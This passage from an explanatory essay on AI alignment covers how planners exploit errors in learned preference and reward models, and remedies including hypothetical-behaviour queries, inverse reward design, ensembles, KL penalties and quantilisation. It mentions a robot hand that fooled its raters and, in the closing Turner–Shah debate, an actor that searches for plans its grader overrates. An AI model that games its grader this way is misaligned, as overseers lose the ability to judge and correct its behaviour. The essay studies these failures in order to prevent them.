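One common view is that a label should match the person's considered preference, meaning what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. The best argument for this view is that it explains why a label is wrong without relying on anyone else's values. The people who rewarded the robot hand would have changed their answers if they had seen it from the side, and the user with the empty log would object on learning that the installation had failed.

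Considered preference is less helpful for Derek, because he could know all the facts and still judge differently before and after becoming a poet. Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story but keeping the same numbers can change people's intuitions. If the recommender had introduced Bob to difficult music that he grew to love, many people would call the influence good. A defender of considered preference could reply that people also have views about which influences on them are acceptable, and that these views should count too, but a system might change those views as well.

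Some critics doubt that a single true preference exists. To infer a preference, we have to describe a person as having goals and making mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that very different descriptions can fit the same behaviour. Several of these descriptions may be reasonable, and people's own ideas about how their behaviour should be interpreted are often vague or contradictory. Critics can still explain why the robot hand was a failure, because it was bad under every reasonable description of what the raters wanted. But reasonable descriptions of Derek disagree about what he wants, and there may be no further fact for a preference model to discover.

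Defenders of considered preference can accept most of this. Where all reasonable descriptions agree, they can call the result the person's considered preference, so the two sides differ only about cases where reasonable descriptions disagree. Even if those cases have no right answer, someone still has to decide what a system should do in them, since Derek's assistant must either encourage him or not.

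*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests aligning each AI system with norms that people agree on for that kind of system, rather than with everyone's preferences combined into one score. It argues that combining preferences this way ignores how much people's values conflict, and confuses what people want overall with their judgements about whether something meets a particular standard. For example, a passenger who is late for a flight might want the taxi to speed while agreeing that taxis shouldn't. A norm against changing people's beliefs to get more clicks would rule out what the recommender did to Bob, without anyone having to decide which version of him is right.

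One objection is that people need reasons to agree on a norm, and those reasons will often be their preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions. It assumes that such agreements maximise mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, but acknowledges other possible standards, such as choosing a solution that nobody could reasonably reject. Supporters of norms can answer that a system could use preferences as evidence of what people would agree to without maximising them. Norms also leave many choices open. A speed limit doesn't determine whether a taxi should take the quick route or the one with fewer turns, and a learned model of the passenger's preferences could still make that choice.

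## How can a planner be kept from exploiting the model's errors?

When a planner exploits an error in a preference model, it also reveals the error, because the model scores the chosen plan too highly. The simplest remedy is to have people label the behaviour that the model favours, then retrain the model with the new labels.

### Retraining on the policy's own behaviour

In the earlier selection example, one plan in 1,000 was terrible but scored far above the rest. A person who reviewed plans at random would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a terrible one. A person who reviewed only the top-scoring plan from each batch of 1,000 would have the same chance after three reviews.

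The number of labels needed depends on how well the model generalises from each one. After someone rejects the 12-minute route through the ambulance bay, the model might learn to avoid all ambulance bays or only that road. If it learns to avoid only that road, the planner will choose a route through another hospital's ambulance bay, and someone will have to reject that route too.

The amount of human feedback used varies a lot. Christiano and colleagues needed hundreds of comparisons for simulated robots and thousands for Atari games. In 2026, Ren and colleagues used over 11,000 driver takeovers, and their planner improved more from these than from imitating the recorded trajectories.

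More labels don't always fix the model. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, policies still behaved badly after 50 rounds of new comparisons. Retraining also depends on people recognising bad behaviour. The people who thought the robot hand had grasped the object would have made the same mistake about every new clip of that behaviour.

Another drawback of the method is that a policy has to make a mistake before anyone can label the mistake. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not when a real car drives into an ambulance bay.

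### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, keep a planner from exploiting the preference model's errors by asking people about trajectories that nobody has carried out. They first train a generative model to predict which starting situations are likely and what each action leads to, then use it to compose these trajectories. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.

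Someone has to choose a fixed reward for each label. The predicted reward for a step is the average of these rewards, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities. If good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, a step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.

To choose a question, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the question would be, p is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. The program uses four versions of J in turn:

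| What the program looks for | Why ask about it |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement between the networks | The answer is likely to change the predictions |
| The highest predicted reward | The model may be overrating bad behaviour |
| The lowest predicted reward | The data may contain few unsafe steps |
| The greatest difference from trajectories already labelled | The networks may all be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour |

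Disagreement between networks is different from uncertainty about the label. Suppose a step can only be "good" or "unsafe", and one network gives it a 90% chance of being good while another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is 0.37. If both networks gave a second step a 50% chance, the average would be the same but the divergence would be zero. The program would request a label for the first step, where the networks have learned different rules, before the second, where both give even odds.

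A search for the highest predicted reward would find the shortcut through the ambulance bay, and the driver could label it unsafe on a screen before any car went there. This works only if the generative model can produce an ambulance bay and the driver can recognise one.

After each round, the networks train on the new labels. The person can stop once the highest-scoring trajectories look good, the lowest-scoring ones look bad, and the ones the networks disagree about are hard for a person to judge too.

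In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left corner, so it rarely went near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right. Reddy and colleagues compared their method, which collects labels on hypothetical behaviour, with a program that collected labels on its current policy's trajectories, as in ordinary retraining. The retraining program did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and its agent fell into the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. The program that used hypothetical behaviour recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

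The retrained model had also learned to give high scores for continuing up and to the right past the goal. This resembles the error in the feeding task, where the score kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth.

The size of the difference isn't typical, because the researchers designed the map so that the policy would seldom see the trap. Labelling random positions from all over the map also worked, but took more questions. Much of the advantage therefore came from asking about places the policy hadn't visited. In a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, the four kinds of question worked clearly better than random ones.

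The best value of λ varied too. The program did best on the map when it could ask about positions the agent could not reach, and in the racing game when it asked about driving that obeyed the learned rules of motion. The researchers suggest that people would find unrealistic images hard to interpret, but the experiments did not test how well real people can judge imaginary driving, because the users were simulated and applied the true reward.

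The method also carries real-world risk. Training the generative model requires data about what actions do, and the researchers collected theirs by acting at random, which can lead to unsafe states. They point out that the same model can serve many later tasks, and that it could learn from safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead of random actions.

### Treating a reward as evidence

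However many questions a person answers, a robot may later encounter something those questions didn't cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how it can plan in such cases. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on a map that has only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about.

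The written reward gives lava no penalty, so a robot that takes it literally may plan a route through lava to reach the target. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour on her training map, without assuming anything about how well that reward works elsewhere.

Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and φ̃ the average feature counts of a robot that follows them on the training map. The probability that her true weights are w is then

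P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written. Z is hard to calculate, because each of those rewards requires the robot to solve a new planning problem. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations with the feature counts φ̃ and running maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

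The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The formula therefore always multiplies the lava weight by zero, and the written reward leaves every possible lava weight as plausible as it was under the prior.

Suppose a step on dirt costs 1, and the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The robot can take four steps on dirt and two on lava, or ten steps on dirt to go around:

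| Weight for a step on lava | Return through the lava | Return around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | +16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average return over the possible reward weights goes through the lava, as it would if it took the written reward literally. The uncertainty makes no difference because averaging over the weights is the same as planning with their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise its worst-case return over those weights, which makes it go around the lava.

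Caution would also help the feeding robot, whose data fitted both a penalty for distance from the mouth and a reward for moving forwards. Moving past the mouth scores worse under the penalty, so a robot that kept both rules and planned for the worst case would stop at the mouth.

The researchers tested inverse reward design on grid maps where 5% of the cells were lava. When the robot had a sensor reading for each kind of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. It also helped on maps where some cells registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so either could have been the one that mattered to Alice, and the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

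In harder versions, the robot had no reading for lava and instead received 50 numbers for each cell. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did much worse when software first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward depended on the result. The classification isn't a weighted sum of the numbers, so the method had to find weights that matched the resulting behaviour and also work out how uncertain those weights were. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the software was fairly likely to classify at least one lava cell as a target.

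Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward's zero point is arbitrary. If every candidate reward gives zero for standing still, a cautious robot will stand still unless moving is better under all of them. The best reference point in these tests was the average behaviour on the training map, which made the robot prefer routes like the ones Alice had seen. This suited maps that were mostly familiar, but the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

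A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, so it would go around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer when plausible rewards conflict. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the robot's features. If the robot described terrain only by its colour, there might be no weights that penalised lava without penalising something harmless.

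### Ensembles and shared errors

Listing every reward that fits the data is impractical for a large neural network, so a common substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained on the same task. A cautious planner can use the lowest score that any network gives a plan, or subtract a penalty when the networks disagree.

Suppose five networks give a dangerous shortcut scores of 20, −4, −5, −5 and −6. The average is 0 and the lowest score is −6, so a planner that uses either number is unlikely to choose the shortcut. Neither method helps if all five networks give it 20, because the average and the lowest score are then both 20.

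Ensembles therefore work best against errors that vary between networks, like the accidental high scores in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. They could also help in Chen and colleagues' water-carrying task, where the random seed affected what a network learned to reward. If an ensemble contained both kinds of network, they would disagree when the water was still but the agent was far from the goal.

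Networks are more likely to share an error if they share data or inputs. Reddy and colleagues trained every network on all the labels and varied only the random seed. If no label covers an ambulance bay, or the inputs don't show one, the networks may all give the shortcut a high score. The feeding robot's networks could also all learn that further forward is better, because that rule fits nearly every recorded attempt.

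Reward models trained on different data can still make the same errors. Robometer and RoboReward learned from different collections of robot videos, but training on either model's scores made Luo and colleagues' robot open the wrong drawer more often. This may be partly because both models started from versions of the same vision-language model. A planner that relied on a score whenever the two models agreed could still favour the wrong drawer.

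### Staying close to familiar behaviour

If engineers can't find the remaining errors, they can limit how much the planner searches. In the selection example, considering about 45 plans gave better results than considering thousands. But finding that number required knowing how common and how bad the flawed plans were, which an engineer wouldn't know.

Another option is to penalise the planner for departing from familiar behaviour, such as what people do. The Kullback–Leibler penalty from the drawer study does this. It weights each plan by exp(k · score), so a smaller k keeps the policy closer to familiar behaviour.

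This penalty offers little protection if a few scores are extremely high. In the selection example, the flawed plans score 20. With k = 0.2, their share rises from 0.1% to 5%, while the ordinary plans improve by only 0.2 on average. With k = 0.3, the flawed plans' share is 27%. No value of k raises the average true value above 0.1, because an extreme score can outweigh the penalty long before the ordinary plans improve much.

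Limiting the scores fixes this. If every score is between 0 and 1, no plan can become more than exp(k) times as likely as before, or about 7.4 times for k = 2. The penalty then limits how common any bad behaviour can become if it was rare to begin with.

Recent robot experiments show that staying close to familiar behaviour can help but doesn't prevent every failure. Lee and colleagues' robot kept its pretrained policy and improved greatly with RoboReward's scores. But in about half of Luo and colleagues' runs with frozen policies, failures involving the wrong object still became more common, because the robot's familiar behaviour already included them.

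### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, limits the planner regardless of how large the scores are. The planner starts with a base distribution, such as plans that a person might plausibly make. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities the same as in the base distribution.

If q is 10%, the planner discards the lower 90% of the distribution, and each remaining plan becomes ten times as likely. In general, if P is the base distribution and Q is the quantiliser's,

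Q(τ) ≤ P(τ) / q

for every plan τ. Now let c(τ) be the harm a plan would do, which can be any number that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(τ) and adding up over all the plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under P) / q.

If plans like a human driver's would injure someone once in ten million trips, a planner that samples from the top 10% of those plans would injure someone at most once in a million. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why.

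In the selection example, the flawed plans have the highest scores, so they are always in the top fraction. The table uses the original distribution of plans as the base:

| Fraction q | Chance of a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

The chance of a flawed plan is 0.1% divided by q, which is as high as the bound allows. A planner that took the best of 1,000 plans would average −2.3 and do worse with a larger search. Quantilising avoids getting worse as the search grows because generating more plans doesn't change q. But choosing q well still requires some idea of how much harm the base distribution would do.

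The bound is weak if the base distribution often causes harm. The pretrained robot in the drawer task opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so the bound would allow sampling from its top 10% to open the wrong drawer every time. The base distribution usually comes from a learned model of human behaviour, and if that model sometimes produces plans no person would make, the harm from those plans raises the bound. The bound also applies to each decision separately, so the expected harm adds up over a million trips. A quantiliser also gives up any plan that is much better than what the base distribution ordinarily produces.

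*The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) proposes a test that could compare quantilisation with other methods. A program receives a limited set of inputs with scores from a hidden function and has to choose a new input with a high true value. Most inputs have negative values, and the program can abstain and get zero. The organisers can make some of the scores wrong, or they can restrict choices to a region with few scored examples, which is like a planner entering an unfamiliar scene. The test would reward programs that take acceptable options and abstain when in doubt. John_Maxwell reports no results.

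### Should a planner seek high scores at all?

All these methods still use a planner that searches for high-scoring plans. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this design is a mistake. His example is an AI system meant to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, fooling the grader serves that goal as well as making diamonds does, and a capable enough actor will search for plans that the grader overrates.

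Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, both sons would behave the same way. But the son who cares about ratings might notice that his mother likes the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. He would then spend less time working and more time near the teacher. If he became far more intelligent, he might look for an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan the highest rating. The son who cares about hard work has no reason to do either.

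On this view, a grader for a goal as simple as planting flowers would have the same weakness, so the problem isn't the complexity of human values. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He is also sceptical of quantilisation, because it isn't clear which base distribution and cutoff would give mostly good plans.

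His objection applies most clearly to planners whose only objective is a learned score. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best, if they want a good result and not a high rating. It also doesn't apply to using a grader during training, as long as the trained system doesn't end up pursuing the grades.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the alternative has a version of the same problem. He argued that nearly every promising proposal relies on people for information about what is good and uses it to select what the system does. If the information is wrong, the process selects for something slightly different from what people want. The mother might accidentally raise a son who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds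 and reward an AI system for showing them, the system may come to value pictures.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother imperfectly and still treat her well, because that love is one influence on their decisions and they aren't searching for ways to exploit its flaws. With a grader, a single badly overrated plan can be disastrous, because the actor is searching for plans that score highly. Shah agreed that small gaps in a value needn't be disastrous. He was more worried about a system that learned the wrong value and pursued it with all its ability. He also thought an imperfect grader could be good enough if the actor couldn't find its remaining errors, especially if the grader could see the reasoning behind each plan.

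Charles Foster, who defended Turner's side in an exchange with Shah, argued that designers who want a system to make diamonds have less to get right if they instil values than if they use a grader. With values, they only have to give the system the intended goal of making diamonds, whereas with a grader they have to give the actor the intended goal of high grades and also build a grader it can't exploit. Shah accepted this comparison, but argued that the difficulty in both approaches comes from the need to evaluate plans accurately. Trainers who can't do that will reward the wrong behaviour and instil the wrong values, while trainers who can do it already have a robust grader.

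Shah acknowledged that this argument was loose. Evaluations that were 80% of the way to being right might be enough to instil good values, while a grader under constant attack might need to be more than 99% of the way there. He also agreed that successfully instilling good values would remove the danger Turner describes. He thought neither design was clearly better, and Foster came to agree, though he still found values more promising.

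Turner conceded that a grader safe from every possible plan might exist in theory, and that the problem should be mild when the system has only a few simple actions to choose from. He didn't claim to know how to instil values perfectly, and thought a very capable system with bad values would be disastrous. He also accepted that a system with good values could still be fooled, for example by someone who controlled what it saw. Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that people who consider only a few ideas still talk themselves into cults and dangerous ideologies. Turner said this raised his estimate of how often even a limited search finds harmful ideas, but he didn't think it weakened his case against searching for the highest-rated plan.

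The drawer study gives some support to Shah. After training, the robot no longer used Robometer's scores and wasn't searching for actions that Robometer would wrongly score highly. It still opened the wrong drawer more often, because the scores had reinforced that behaviour during training. A grader's errors can therefore continue to affect a system's behaviour after the system stops using the grader to make decisions.

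Turner's distinction still matters for a planner that keeps using the score. Every time it makes a decision, the planner searches the scene for whatever the model overrates. A trained policy doesn't do this search, although it can repeat the mistakes it learned and make new ones in unfamiliar scenes. If the preference model has no penalty for ambulance bays, the planner might find one in any new city.
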